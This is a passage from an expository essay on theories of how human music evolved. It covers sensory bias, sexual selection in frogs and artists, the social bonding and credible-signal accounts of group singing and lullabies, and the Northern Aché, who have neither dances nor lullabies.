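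Across all pairs, people chose the animals' favourite 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When James and colleagues counted only pairs for which the animals' preference was at least two to one, agreement rose to 56.4%, and for at least three to one it was 59.5%. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster on average when they agreed with the animals.

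James and colleagues call the effect relatively subtle, but the players were inconsistent. When they heard the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. Someone who picks their real favourite three times out of four would be about that consistent. Even people with the same tastes as the animals might therefore have agreed with them only about 75% of the time, so the observed agreement of 59.5% is more impressive than it looks.

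Whether people agreed with the animals depended on how the two sounds differed. Both liked calls with added trills, clicks or chucks. People shared the frogs' preference for lower-pitched calls and the crickets' preference for an ancestral chirp over a recently evolved purr. They did not reliably agree with the animals about calls that differed in speed.

Zebra finches were an exception. Young males normally learn their song from an adult. Females prefer learned songs to those of males who grew up without a tutor, but people preferred the untutored songs. Shared features of hearing may be enough to make a chuck attractive to a person, but recognising a well-learned song probably requires knowing what zebra finches are supposed to sound like.

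No single acoustic feature predicted the choices of both people and animals across the whole collection. People who spent more time listening to music agreed with the animals more, but musical experts and people who could identify animals by their sounds did not. Ryan, who co-wrote the study, attributes the overlap to basic features of the nervous system that many animals share. Tamra Mendelson, a biologist who was not involved in the study, told Rott (2026) in *Humans and animals find the same sounds 'beautiful'* that people and other animals often do not like the same things.

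Selection cannot have favoured people for enjoying the calls of Panamanian frogs. This enjoyment must be a by-product of how people hear, whether humans and frogs inherited that hearing from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. The study therefore supports sensory bias as a source of tastes in both humans and frogs, and is compatible with the by-product view of music. It provides little evidence on whether human music evolved in courtship, since the players were not choosing partners.

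### Miller's theory and what it predicts

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived Darwin's proposal around 2000 and extended it to art. In his view, as Nettle and Clegg (2005) summarize it in *Schizotypy, creativity and mating success in humans*, artistic production began as a costly display of quality that attracts mates, like the peacock's tail and the bowerbird's bower. *The Peacock Fallacy* lists the abilities that art might display, including creativity, concentration, coordination and dexterity. If these abilities correlate with good general condition, a potential partner could infer something about a carver's genes from a fine carving.

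Supporters of the theory often begin with music's drawbacks. *Attractiveness Ratings for Musicians and Non-musicians* notes that music could have attracted predators or hostile clans, kept the young and weak awake, and required practice time that people needed for finding food. It argues that, in evolutionary terms, such serious drawbacks suggest music also brought some advantage. But they don't show what that advantage was or whether it still exists, so the theory needs more specific predictions, of which it makes several.

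One prediction concerns sex differences. Mothers have to invest more in each child than fathers do, through pregnancy and nursing, so a poor choice of mate does them more harm. On the usual theory, women should therefore be the better judges of music and men the more elaborate performers. Another prediction is that musical interest or skill should change noticeably at puberty, because traits that evolved for courtship tend to develop then, as beards and deep voices do.

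Both runaway selection and costly signalling also predict that musical and artistic people had more success in mating, measured by the number or quality of their partners and, without contraception, by the number of their children.

Finally, people should differ in musical ability, partly for genetic reasons. If everyone performed equally well, choosers could not use the display to compare potential mates. If music advertises good genes, the genes that affect musical ability should also affect other signs of quality, such as intelligence or health. Runaway selection does not require this overlap, since the preferred trait need not indicate anything else.

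### The success of artists and musicians

Nettle and Clegg ran one of the first direct tests. They wanted to know why traits that predict schizophrenia persist although people with the illness have few children, and suspected that the same traits make healthy people more creative and therefore more attractive. They surveyed 425 British adults, including poets and visual artists recruited through a magazine, a website and a directory. Among both men and women, those who described themselves as serious or professional artists or poets reported more sexual partners since the age of 18 than hobbyists and people who produced no art. But the serious artists did not spend more time in steady relationships or have more children.

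The result fits Miller's theory, but serious artists may differ from non-artists in other ways, such as whom they meet and how freely they live. *Status and mating success amongst visual artists* (Clegg, Nettle and Miell, 2011) therefore compared artists with one another. Among 236 heterosexual visual artists, the more successful men had more partners than the less successful men, even after adjusting for age, income and the length of the current relationship. The study found no such difference among women.

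Clegg and colleagues measured success by combining several answers, including how seriously the artists took their work, how much time they spent on it and what it sold for. The number of partners the men had was correlated with how much time they spent on art, how they rated their own status and what share of their income came from art, but not significantly with the prices of their work or how long they had exhibited it. Of these measures, prices and exhibitions depend most on other people's opinion of the art, so one would expect them to matter if the art itself attracted partners. The main analysis included only 55 men. The successful men also tended to have longer relationships, contrary to what the researchers expected.

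A much larger study found almost nothing of the kind for music. In *Did sexual selection shape human music?*, Mosing, Verweij and colleagues (2014) used data on more than 10,000 Swedish twins. The twins had taken tests of pitch, melody and rhythm, and had rated their own musical achievement on a seven-point scale, from no involvement in music to wide recognition as a professional. Mosing and colleagues compared these results with the twins' number of sexual partners, age at first intercourse, interest in short-term relationships and number of children.

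Men with higher musical achievement had slightly more children, but the correlation was only 0.09, so achievement accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many children men had. The other associations were either absent or the opposite of what the theory predicts. Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All* reports that men and women who did well on the musical tests had sex for the first time at a later age than those who did badly. People with more musical ability or achievement were also less interested in short-term relationships.

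Mosing and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explain 38% of the variation in musical aptitude among men and 51% among women, although both estimates are very uncertain. For musical achievement, the estimates were 57% for men and only 9% for women. Miller's theory predicts genetic variation in aptitude, but most psychological traits show some, so this finding hardly distinguishes his theory from others. His theory also makes a more specific prediction, that musical ability shares genetic influences with other signs of quality. Mosing and colleagues tested this for intelligence, reaction time and height, and found clear evidence only of a genetic link between musical aptitude and intelligence in men. They found no significant genetic link between musical ability and any of the measures of mating success.

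*How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* defends the theory by pointing out that Mosing and colleagues had to use measures not designed for this purpose. It is also hard to infer how music affected ancient mating from modern Sweden, where people can hear the world's best musicians at any time and contraception separates sex from having children. But contraception cannot explain why musical people did not have more sexual partners.

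In *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*, Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by interviewing 231 Asmat and Kamoro men in Papua. Families there are large, and master woodcarvers have high prestige. Any man with the desire and basic skill can take up carving. The 101 carvers had an average of 4.45 children, compared with 3.64 for the 130 other men.

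Some of this gap was due to age. After a simple adjustment for age, carvers still had about 0.6 more children, a statistically significant difference. When Sorokowski and colleagues allowed for men's families growing quickly at first and then levelling off, the difference shrank to about 0.5 and was no longer significant. It disappeared once they also adjusted for the men's conscientiousness, creativity and coordination.

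This last result is ambiguous. Hard-working and inventive men may have more children and also be more likely to become carvers, with carving itself making no difference. But if carving attracts women *because* it reveals that a man is hard-working and inventive, the same calculation would remove the effect that Miller's theory predicts. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know whether women learn something from a man's carvings that they could not learn by watching him work, and whether they act on it. Sorokowski and colleagues also did not measure how good the carvings were. *The Collector Hypothesis* mentions another Papuan group in which more creative men had fewer children and partners, but this does not settle the matter either, because the researchers had not checked whether those men were artists.

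Experiments on attraction have had similarly mixed results. *The Collector Hypothesis* also cites a study in which people rated musicians' profiles as no more attractive than other people's. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* cites several recent experiments as support for Darwin. For instance, listening to music can make strangers' faces seem more attractive. This doesn't show that music evolved for courtship, since soft lighting may have the same effect. A more relevant test is whether people prefer the person who made the music, and some of the early evidence for this has not held up. Bertolo, Müllensiefen and colleagues (2023), in *Human Music Perception Ability is Not a Sexually Dimorphic Trait*, note that a paper reporting that women are more attracted to men with musical ability was retracted. A reported preference among women for more complex music around ovulation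 also failed to replicate.

### Sex, age and occasion

Bertolo and colleagues then tested the prediction about sex differences. In online tests, 360,009 men and 194,291 women tried to pick out a melody with a wrong note, a singer who was out of tune and a series of beeps that did not fit the beat. Women did slightly better at noticing bad tuning, and men did slightly better at the other two tasks. The largest difference between the sexes was 0.11 standard deviations, compared with about 1.6 for height. The music was all Western pop and the participants were volunteers, but a large female advantage in musical judgement would probably have shown up in a sample of this size.

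Clegg and colleagues cite studies estimating that men produce about ten times as many creative products, such as artworks, books and scientific discoveries, as women do. They add that expectations about what men and women should do may explain much of this difference. Mehr and colleagues point out that nearly all professional orchestral musicians were men half a century ago, whereas leading orchestras now approach parity, a change too fast to be genetic.

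Defenders can reply that men choose too. In most mammals a male contributes little beyond sperm, but human fathers often help raise their children for years, so it matters to them whom they have children with. Under *mutual mate choice*, both sexes display and judge each other's displays. *Nocturnal selective pressures on the evolution of human musicality* describes how both sexes can evolve ornaments in birds when both parents care for the young, pairs mostly stay faithful and partners defend a territory together. Complex song and duetting are also associated with social monogamy in primates. On this view, the similarity of men and women in musical ability is to be expected.

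*The sexual selection of creativity* reports that Mosing's team considered their results compatible with this model, in which men and women both use music to attract long-term partners. They suggested that musical skill might advertise discipline, conscientiousness or kindness, and so attract better partners rather than more of them. Clegg's successful male artists had longer relationships, which fits this idea, but Nettle and Clegg found that serious artists spent no more of their lives in steady relationships than other people did.

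Mutual choice makes the theory more plausible for a species like ours, but it also removes the prediction that was easiest to check. A good test now would measure whether musical people end up with healthier, kinder or more capable partners than equally intelligent and conscientious people who are not musical. None of these studies of artists and musicians measured that.

The objections about age and occasion also apply to mutual mate choice. Mehr and colleagues note that people of all ages make and enjoy music, and that no part of musical ability appears at puberty. Young children and adults enjoy each other's songs. People also sing while they work, heal the sick, greet visitors and mourn. Love songs are common across cultures, but listeners are only slightly able to recognize them by sound. Men's and women's voices differ in ways that matter for mating, but singing neither exaggerates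 those differences nor reveals them more reliably than speech does.

A defender might answer that music began in courtship and people later found other uses for it, just as feathers first kept birds warm and later took on other functions. But feathers still keep birds warm, and their structure still shows traces of that older function. Mehr and colleagues, who anticipate this answer, argue that if music had evolved for courtship, it should likewise have kept some typical features of a courtship display. They think its features better fit signals between groups and between parents and infants. Even among songbirds, many species use song to advertise a territory as well as to court mates.

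The case against music as a specialised courtship display is therefore fairly strong, but music may still help people find partners. Dubourg argues that once people had evolved a liking for music-like sounds, for whatever reason, individuals could use that liking to show off their skills and gain lovers, reputation or money. This would resemble what male túngara frogs did with the chuck, except that people used invention and learning instead of genetic change.

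### Is a runaway taste a proxy?

Even if human music did not evolve this way, other tastes probably did, and they make it harder to say when selection has produced a new goal. A preference that evolved through costly signalling is a proxy, much as the taste for sugar is. The display correlated with the quality of a mate, so someone who knew which tasks unfit males find difficult could roughly predict what females would like. A sensory bias may also be a proxy, for food, danger or whatever else the sense evolved to detect. The male's display then exploits that bias as sucralose exploits the taste for sugar.

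Runaway selection is different, because the long tail in Fisher's process need not indicate anything about the male. One can still call the preference a proxy for descendants. In the example above, a long-tailed hatchling could expect one mating on average and a short-tailed hatchling only 0.8, so a female who chose a long-tailed mate would tend to have more grandchildren through her sons. But that is true only because other females also like long tails, whereas sugar contains calories whether or not anybody enjoys it. If all the females came to prefer short tails, a long tail would lose its advantage even though nothing else in the environment had changed.

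This makes a runaway taste a better candidate for a new goal than the taste for sweetness. Somebody who knew only the selection pressure could predict that females might come to prefer some exaggerated trait, but not whether it would be a long tail, a blue feather or a trill, because that depends on small accidents at the start. The need to leave descendants limits how much of a burden the trait can become but does little to determine what the trait is. It seems reasonable to say that selection created a new thing to want, even though it did so, as always, by favoring traits that leave more descendants.

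It is harder to tell whether the animal wants the display for its own sake. A female túngara frog will hop towards a loudspeaker playing male calls, but probably because she takes it for a frog. The people who played James's game knew that the calls would not lead them to a mate, and they still tended to prefer the ones with trills and chucks.

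## Group singing and lullabies as signals or bonds

People also make a great deal of music that has no obvious connection with courtship. They sing at funerals, march to drums and sing babies to sleep. Two papers that grew out of a 2017 symposium in France tried to explain why, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published them together in 2021 with commentaries from other researchers. Both teams argued that selection favoured some musical abilities, but they disagreed about why. Savage and colleagues argued that making music together creates and strengthens social bonds. Mehr and colleagues argued that music gives listeners trustworthy information about the people making it.

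### Bonding with many people at once

Monkeys and apes maintain friendships partly by grooming each other's fur. In some species, an animal with reliable allies rises in rank and leaves more young. But an animal normally grooms only one companion at a time, and Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social life, argued that this takes too much time once a group has more than about 20 members. As human groups grew, our ancestors would have needed a way to bond with several people at once.

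Laughter can bond a group, but it is hard to start on purpose or keep up. Savage and colleagues think music worked better because people can start it when they like, continue all night and include anyone who can clap or stamp.

They support this by pointing to features of music that help a group more than a soloist. A steady beat lets people predict when the next sound will come, so they can sing and move together. Metre, the grouping of beats into strong and weak, lets them come in at different moments without losing their place. The fixed notes of a scale make pitch predictable too, whereas pitch in speech slides. Repetition makes a song easy to join. Men's and women's voices also differ by roughly an octave, an interval at which two voices blend especially well, and chimpanzees' voices don't differ this way. Savage and colleagues suggest that this difference may be an adaptation for singing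 together, although deep male voices could just as well have evolved because they sound threatening.

The proposed mechanism begins with the brain's dopamine system, which responds when a listener correctly anticipates the next beat or note, as it does to food and money. People who perform together make the same predictions at the same time, so they share the reward. Singing and dancing also seem to release endorphins, the body's own opioids, and possibly the hormone oxytocin, both of which play a part in attachment. The performers come to associate the pleasure with one another and still feel friendlier after the music stops. The pleasure also brings them back to learn more songs.

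Savage and colleagues take up Patel's suggestion that invention came first and selection followed, but they think this happened in many rounds. People who joined in more easily with early chanting or stamping would have made more allies and left more descendants, whose better musical abilities would have made further inventions possible. Similarly, the invention of milking led selection in some populations to favour adults who could digest milk. The advantage goes to individuals with more or better friends, so the argument does not require musical groups to outcompete unmusical ones.

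### Does music make people friendlier?

Many experiments suggest that making music together bonds people. Savage and colleagues cite studies in which young children shared more after a musical game than after a similar game without music, and in which 14-month-olds were more helpful to a stranger who sang a song the infants knew from a parent. Adults in singing classes felt close to each other sooner than adults in other classes. In another study, members of a choir of more than 80 people reported larger increases in closeness than members of smaller choirs, as one would expect if music is especially good at bonding large groups.

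The evidence for endorphins is indirect, because measuring them in the brain is invasive and expensive. Researchers instead measure pain tolerance, which endorphins raise. People tolerate more pain after singing or dancing in time with others, but not if they have taken naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, so endorphins are probably involved. It is less clear that music is special, because exertion during a dance raises pain tolerance separately from synchrony.

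A more serious weakness of the friendliness studies is that participants who have just drummed in time with strangers may guess that the experimenter expects them to feel close. Atwood, Mehr and Schachner raised this problem in *Expectancy effects threaten the inferential validity of synchrony-prosociality research* (2020), and Schachner is also on Savage's team. Savage and colleagues reply that the effect survived in experiments that removed such suggestions, including one in virtual reality. But they acknowledge that reviews of the whole literature could not establish whether music or a steady beat has any effect beyond that of other coordinated behaviour.

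### Would selection have favoured a bonding mechanism?

Even if singing reliably made people friendlier, it might not have evolved for that purpose. Mehr and colleagues point out that stroking a pet reduces anxiety, but nobody thinks humans evolved to stroke pets. They also doubt the argument that music took over the role of grooming. Primate species that live in larger groups spend somewhat more time grooming, but the association is indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for whether they live on the ground and for other ecological differences. Ground-living species may groom more because they pick up more parasites. In six small-scale human societies, people spent about as much time in conversation as one would expect a ground-living ape of our ancestry to spend grooming. If conversation had already replaced grooming, music was not needed to replace it.

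Dunbar had also suggested that living in groups is stressful, and that groups would break up without something to relieve the stress. Mehr and colleagues answer with the example of friends walking close together through a dangerous neighbourhood at night. They bump into each other and do not all fit on the pavement, but they need no singing to stay together, because doing so protects them from muggers. Bowling, Hoeschele and Dunn object in *Progress without exclusion in the search for an evolutionary basis of music* (2021) that this argument explains why animals live in groups, but not how they behave once they are in one. That seems right, because everybody in a group may be safer from predators, but those with good friends may still do better than those without.

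Cheats pose a harder problem. If singing together made everyone generous, a mutation that blocked this effect would let its carriers benefit from other singers' generosity without giving anything back. Selection would favour the mutation, and the bonding effect would disappear unless people could tell who had really become attached to them, or the carriers lost out in some other way. Mehr and colleagues report in their reply that two commentators, Kennedy and Radford, therefore suggested that some of the bonding effects depend on music being a credible signal.

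Mehr and colleagues also think music is an inefficient way to coordinate a group, because it takes time and energy and enemies can hear it. In a rowing race, the person who keeps the crew in time calls "row!" instead of singing. Bowling and colleagues reply that a regularly repeated call is more like music than like ordinary speech. The meaning of the word hardly matters, and Chinese dragon boat crews row to a drum.

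### What a choir reveals to strangers

A *credible signal* is a display that receivers can trust because it is hard to fake, whether or not it takes much effort to produce. Wolf howls are a simple example. If a listener can make out six different howls at once, the pack contains at least six wolves. The signal is credible even if howling takes little effort, because four wolves cannot produce six voices at the same time.

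Mehr and colleagues think group music began with territorial calls of this kind and came to convey more than a group's size. Early human groups fought some of their neighbours and formed alliances with others to share food or defend land. In either case, they needed to know how well the other group worked together, which was hard for strangers to see. Talk was unreliable because groups had reason to exaggerate their unity. An intricate song or dance in close synchrony was better evidence, because performing one well takes long practice together, and that practice is itself a form of cooperation. A group whose members had just met, or who could not agree to turn up to practise, would perform badly.

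One difficulty is that people who will spend weeks rehearsing a dance may still run away from a fight, so the signal is reliable only to the extent that the two kinds of cooperation go together. The commentator Stewart-Williams asks why outsiders would not judge a group's quality directly. Mehr and colleagues answer that this would require watching the group for a long time, while anyone can judge a performance in an evening.

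Feasts would have been good occasions for such judgements. Among the Mbendjele, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin, people from the surrounding area gather when hunters kill an elephant, and they eat and dance until the meat is gone. Such feasts help to form alliances in many societies. The anthropological record therefore fits the signalling theory, although people also dance at feasts because they enjoy it, as the bonding theory predicts.

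Evidence from birds better distinguishes signalling from bonding. In a study of nearly 10,000 species, singing in pairs or groups was associated over twice as strongly with defending territory as with stable social bonds. Territorial behaviour also seems to have evolved before communal singing. Among magpie-larks, a duetting Australian species, pairs that had been together longer were more likely to coordinate their songs closely. When researchers played recordings inside other pairs' territories, the resident males sang more in response to well-coordinated duets than to poorly coordinated ones, presumably because they took the well-coordinated pairs for a greater threat. This is close to what Mehr and colleagues propose for humans, except that the coalition is a pair.

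The human experiments are less convincing. In one, Hagen and Bryant played people the same music with the instruments in time, consistently out of time or scrambled. Listeners thought the musicians formed a better coalition when they were in time than when they were consistently out of time, but not reliably better than when the music was scrambled. If people judge coalitions by their synchrony, the scrambled version should also have been rated poorly. In another experiment, people listening to marching footsteps judged the marchers more formidable when they were in step. This fits the theory better, although marching is not much like music.

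In *If it quacks like a duck* (2021), Lieberman and Billingsley ask why a group should give its enemies honest information, and quote Sun Tzu's remark that all warfare is based on deception. Mehr and colleagues reply that territorial animals usually signal to avoid a fight. Intruders often withdraw from an occupied territory, which spares both sides injury. Deception may help a group planning an ambush, but a group is better off being heard if it wants its neighbours to stay away.

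### What a lullaby reveals to a baby

The second part of the signalling theory concerns parents and infants, whose interests overlap but are not identical. Suppose that an hour of a mother's attention would benefit her baby by an amount *b*, and would cost an older child *c* because she has less time for that child. She is equally related to both, sharing half her genes with each by descent, so giving the baby the hour raises her inclusive fitness when

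½*b* > ½*c*, or simply *b* > *c*.

The baby is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling. From the point of view of its genes, taking the hour pays when

*b* > ½*c*.

If *b* is 3 and *c* is 4, the mother does better to look after the older child, but selection favours a baby who tries to keep her attention. If the older child is a half-sibling, who shares only a quarter of the baby's genes by descent, the baby's threshold falls to ¼*c* and the conflict is greater. Selection tends to favour babies who demand somewhat more than parents are selected to give, though neither mother nor baby calculates any of this.

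Mehr and colleagues argue that this conflict was unusually strong in our ancestors. Human babies are helpless because most of their brain growth happens after birth. Women in hunter-gatherer societies give birth about twice as often as chimpanzees do, so they have several dependent children at once. A baby can demand attention by crying, but it can't easily tell whether it is getting any. It can feel milk arriving, but a parent who is touching it may be asleep, and one who is looking at it may be thinking of something else.

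Singing gives the baby better evidence that a parent is paying attention. The baby can hear roughly how far away the singer is, and a parent who is singing cannot talk to another adult at the same time. Most importantly, the parent can slow down, soften or repeat a phrase as the baby fusses or settles, which requires attending to the baby. Parents can probably sing a familiar lullaby while thinking about something else, so these adjustments are much harder to fake than the song itself.

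People sing to infants in nearly every society that anthropologists have examined, though the Northern Aché of Paraguay appear to be an exception. Listeners can recognise lullabies from cultures they know nothing about, and babies stay calm for longer when they hear singing than when they hear speech. These findings support the signalling theory, but they fit the bonding theory equally well. Savage and colleagues describe lullabies as a way for two people to bond, and cite a study in which music and singing strengthened parents' attachment to their babies more than other play did.

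The third kind of evidence comes from genetics. Some genes behave differently depending on which parent they came from. A mother's later children may have a different father, so a baby's siblings are less likely to share its paternal genes than its maternal ones. Selection should therefore favour paternal genes that make the baby more demanding and maternal genes that make it less so. Two rare disorders upset this balance. Babies with Angelman syndrome, who lack the effect of certain maternal genes, feed greedily and sleep little. Those with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the effect of certain paternal genes, feed weakly and sleep a lot. If song is a sign of parental attention, it should satisfy the demanding group less easily. Mehr and colleagues report that people with Angelman syndrome relax less than usual in response to music, while people with Prader-Willi syndrome relax more.

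Few people would have expected this result without the theory, so it is more impressive than further evidence that babies like singing. But both disorders affect development in many ways, and people with Prader-Willi syndrome also have trouble perceiving pitch. The result would support the theory more strongly if these people responded normally to other kinds of soothing, such as rocking.

Commentators also question whether babies needed the signal. Trehub and Dissanayake argue that ancestral mothers carried their infants and fed them on demand, so the infants were in little danger of neglect. Mehr and colleagues reply that hunter-gatherers do put their babies down and let other people hold them, and that a single lapse of attention could be fatal. Lieberman and Billingsley suggest that baby talk, the high, swooping speech adults use with infants, would have shown attention just as well.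 Mehr and colleagues respond that talking to a baby is easier than singing to combine with an adult conversation. A direct test would compare a parent singing live to a baby with a recording of the same song played back later, which would sound identical but no longer respond to the baby.

### How to test for a musical adaptation

The two theories are hard to separate because each fits so many facts. Fritz (2021), in *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)*, calls Savage's paper a brilliant synthesis but says it is so broad that it will be hard to prove or disprove. Savage and colleagues count courtship, infant care and cooperation in large groups as forms of bonding, and compare the claim that music is for bonding with the claim that vision is for seeing. They also say that frightening outsiders fits the theory, since bringing some people together excludes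 others. It is hard to think of an important use of music that would not fit, whereas the philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

A little probability theory shows why evidence that fits a theory may do nothing to support it. When we compare two explanations, a new finding changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding if the first is true ÷ probability of the finding if the second is true)

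Suppose we expect choir members to feel closer with a probability of 0.9 if music evolved for bonding, and with the same probability if it evolved as a signal. The ratio is then 1, so finding that they do feel closer doesn't change the odds between the two theories. We might expect much the same finding if music is a by-product that people enjoy. An experiment can help us choose between these theories only if the result we expect depends on which one is true.

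Savage and colleagues make some predictions from their social bonding theory. Synchronised music should do more to make performers seem socially close to observers than to make them seem a strong coalition, whereas the signalling theory implies the reverse. People who get no pleasure from music should have weaker social ties. Solitary animals, and those that live in large herds without individual friendships, should lack the features of music that help groups coordinate. According to Mehr and colleagues, the commentators Verpooten and Eens found that singing is not associated with social complexity across species, which counts against a related prediction.

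The signalling theory makes narrower claims but has the same problem. Mehr and colleagues criticise the bonding theory for inferring past selection from present effects, but Bowling and colleagues observe that most of the evidence for signalling also comes from what music does now, in war, ritual and infant care. The signalling theory is also flexible enough to explain apparent exceptions. Patel and von Rueden pointed to the Tsimane of Bolivia, who make little music in groups. Mehr and colleagues answered that the Tsimane are often short of food and have probably had no violent conflict with other groups for centuries, so elaborate performances may not be worth the effort. This is plausible, but researchers could offer the same explanation for any society that turned out not to sing together. To test it, they would have to measure food supplies and competition for allies in many societies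 first, and then predict how much group music each one makes.

The teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mehr and colleagues accept that bonding may result from signalling. When people perform together, each can see that the others have committed themselves and that everyone else sees this too, which makes it safer to cooperate. The teams still disagree about whether the music creates the bond or reveals one that people formed by other means. Dubourg combines the two ideas, suggesting that synchronised music first evolved to advertise coalitions, so hearing it became a sign of having allies. On this account, people later used it even when there was no coalition to advertise, because it still gave them the pleasant feeling of support.

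### Predators and distant listeners

Hagen has since extended the signalling theory to displays aimed at predators. In *The Biological Roots of Music and Dance* (2022), he argues that early humans, who were small and slow and increasingly lived on open ground, faced dangerous carnivores that they could repel only by working together. A synchronised display would have shown a predator that the group had noticed it and would defend itself as a unit. Both sides would gain if the predator then left. Many species, including other primates, use similar signals to deter predators. *Nocturnal selective pressures on the evolution of human musicality* places much of this signalling at night, when people who slept on the ground gathered around fires and could hear each other better than they could see.

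These proposals weaken one argument against the bonding theory. Mehr, Hagen and their co-authors had listed as a disadvantage of music that loud singing might attract predators, but if a chorus drives them away, the noise is an advantage. So far, the case for this depends mainly on comparisons with other animals. Researchers could test it by playing lions recordings of people singing in and out of time and seeing which makes them retreat. Even a clear result would explain only part of music, because a loud, unified chorus might well deter a lion, but its melody is unlikely to make a difference.

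The need to reach distant listeners could also explain why group singing is loud and repetitive. Mehr and colleagues note that apes and other primates have evolved song-like calls made of loud, repeated notes, which they direct at animals far away. Ordinary speech is quieter and less repetitive. Among the Aka of the Congo Basin, neighbouring groups can hear each other's music from some distance. This supports the idea that group singing developed from long-range calls, but those calls could have been meant for rivals, friends or predators. The idea also doesn't explain lullabies, which are quiet.

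### People who sing alone

If either main theory is right, musical pleasure has a different origin from the one Pinker proposed, because selection would have favoured the desire to make or hear music, and not only the hearing, speech and movement that music draws on. Pinker complained that these theories do not explain why music is beautiful. Mehr and colleagues reply that people generally evolved to enjoy what increased their fitness, so their enjoyment of music is unsurprising. That might explain why a parent likes singing to a baby, but not why one melody is lovelier than another, and Mehr and colleagues concede that the details are still unclear.

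It also leaves open what people want from music. People hum in the shower and listen through headphones, when they have nobody to bond with or impress. Savage and colleagues answer that solitary music is often indirectly social. It may remind listeners of the people they first heard it with, and strangers who meet online talk about their musical tastes more than anything else. In *Music as social bonding* (2021), Zou and Wang give the example of the guqin, a Chinese instrument that people usually play alone. For centuries it marked its players as members of a small educated elite.

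Some solitary listeners may want company or status. The replacement test would separate them from the rest. If people's friends were already as devoted to them as any choir could make them, every possible ally knew their group was reliable, and their babies could always tell when they were paying attention, those who went to choir practice only for the company might stop going. Many others would keep singing because they wanted music for its own sake. Savage and colleagues allow for this when they say that the brain connections that make music socially powerful also let people enjoy it alone.

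As for *distance*, someone who knew that groups had to display their unity might have predicted drumming, marching and chanting in time, and someone who knew that babies needed proof of attention might have predicted a soft, responsive voice. Recordings would have been much harder to predict. Akkermann and colleagues (2021) write in *Sound sleep* that lullabies soothe babies even when they come from an unfamiliar culture, and that adults now buy music to help themselves fall asleep. A recorded lullaby keeps playing after everyone has left the room. It imitates a signal that was once hard to fake, and adults who play one to fall asleep know that nobody is singing to them.

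## How songs, dances and tastes change by cultural transmission

The anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than 120 months with the Northern Aché of eastern Paraguay and never saw anybody dance, or sing to a baby. He and Manvir Singh reported this in *Current Biology* in April 2025. Even if selection gave people a liking for music, as in the bonding and signalling theories, it evidently did not ensure that every community would dance or sing lullabies. People also have to learn these practices from one another, and can lose them.

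### A people without dances or lullabies

Hill's fieldwork with the Aché ran from 1977 to 2020. Arizona State University's *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* describes how he shared meals with them, learned their language and listened to their gossip and their crying children. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* reports 3,000 nights of observation, and adds that no other researcher who studied the Aché has recorded group dancing or lullabies either. It is hard to prove that something never happens, but someone who lived so close to these families for so long is unlikely to have missed a lullaby that parents sang regularly.

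The Northern Aché do sing. According to UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors*, adults sing alone, except in church, where missionaries introduced group singing. Men sing mainly about hunting and women about relatives who have died. In one song from 1978, a woman remembers her father cutting down palm trees and says she no longer hears his axe. Children sometimes imitate adults' songs. Parents calm their babies with playful speech, funny faces, smiles and tickling. Singh thinks they would find lullabies useful too, so they probably don't lack lullabies just because they don't need them.

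The closely related Southern Aché play flutes, dance together and, according to ScienceAlert, sing in groups, so the Northern Aché may once have done so too. Singh and Hill think they probably lost these practices, along with shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire, when their population fell sharply. Genetic evidence also suggests a link between the Northern Aché and earlier farming communities, whose other descendants have dances and lullabies. But the loss may be more recent. Puberty ceremonies and hunting magic disappeared after the Northern Aché moved to reservations, and dancing may have disappeared then too.

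A practice is more easily lost in a small population because fewer people know it. Suppose that three people know a dance, and each has an even chance of dying before teaching it to anyone. The chance that the dance is lost is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If twenty people know it, the chance is about one in a million. An epidemic raises the risk because it can kill several of them at once. A gene that everybody carries is much less likely to be lost, since any survivors who have children will pass it on. HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025) puts the Northern Aché population at about 800.

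Singh and Hill compare dancing and lullabies to fire-making, which people must invent and learn, rather than to smiling, which people do without being taught. Patel used the same comparison to argue that music is an invention. The Northern Aché had no dancing or lullabies, so neither is universal among human societies. People also probably don't develop them wherever they would be useful, since Northern Aché parents had fussy babies and knew how to sing.

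As Singh points out, it does not refute the idea that selection prepared people to learn dances or to find lullabies soothing. That preparation might have no visible effect where there were no dances or lullabies to learn. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (2026) likewise treats musicality as a capacity that needs culture and experience to develop. The paper dates the capacity using the first known split between living human populations, which separated the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoisan peoples from everyone else's about 135,000 years ago. Peoples on both sides of the split have music with the same foundations, so the capacity is probably at least that old. The Northern Aché are no exception, because they can sing.

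Studies of infants also suggest that capacity and practice develop separately. Nguyen et al. (2026), in *Development of auditory and spontaneous movement responses to music*, played children's songs and scrambled versions of them to 79 babies. Even three-month-olds had stronger brain responses to the real songs, but only twelve-month-olds moved more to them, by rocking, swaying or making clapping-like movements. None of the babies moved in time with the beat. Something like the beginnings of dance may therefore appear in any child, but these movements are still far from a dance that a whole village knows. Babies also start learning from their surroundings early. According to *Critical Review on the Development and Evolution of Beat Perception*, they begin to prefer rhythms that fit their own culture's music between five and seven months of age.

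A good test would be to play lullabies to Northern Aché babies and see whether singing calms them better than speech. But missionaries may have introduced lullabies since Hill's fieldwork ended, so it may be too late to get a clear result.

### Melodies passed from singer to singer

*Cultural evolution* is change in learned practices as people copy, alter and drop them. Some changes are mistakes, such as a misheard note, and others are deliberate. The limits of memory and the voice make some mistakes more likely than others, so a tune may drift in a particular direction without anyone intending it. People may also choose to copy what they like, what successful or admired people do, or what their group expects. A practice can spread in any of these ways without helping anyone have more children.

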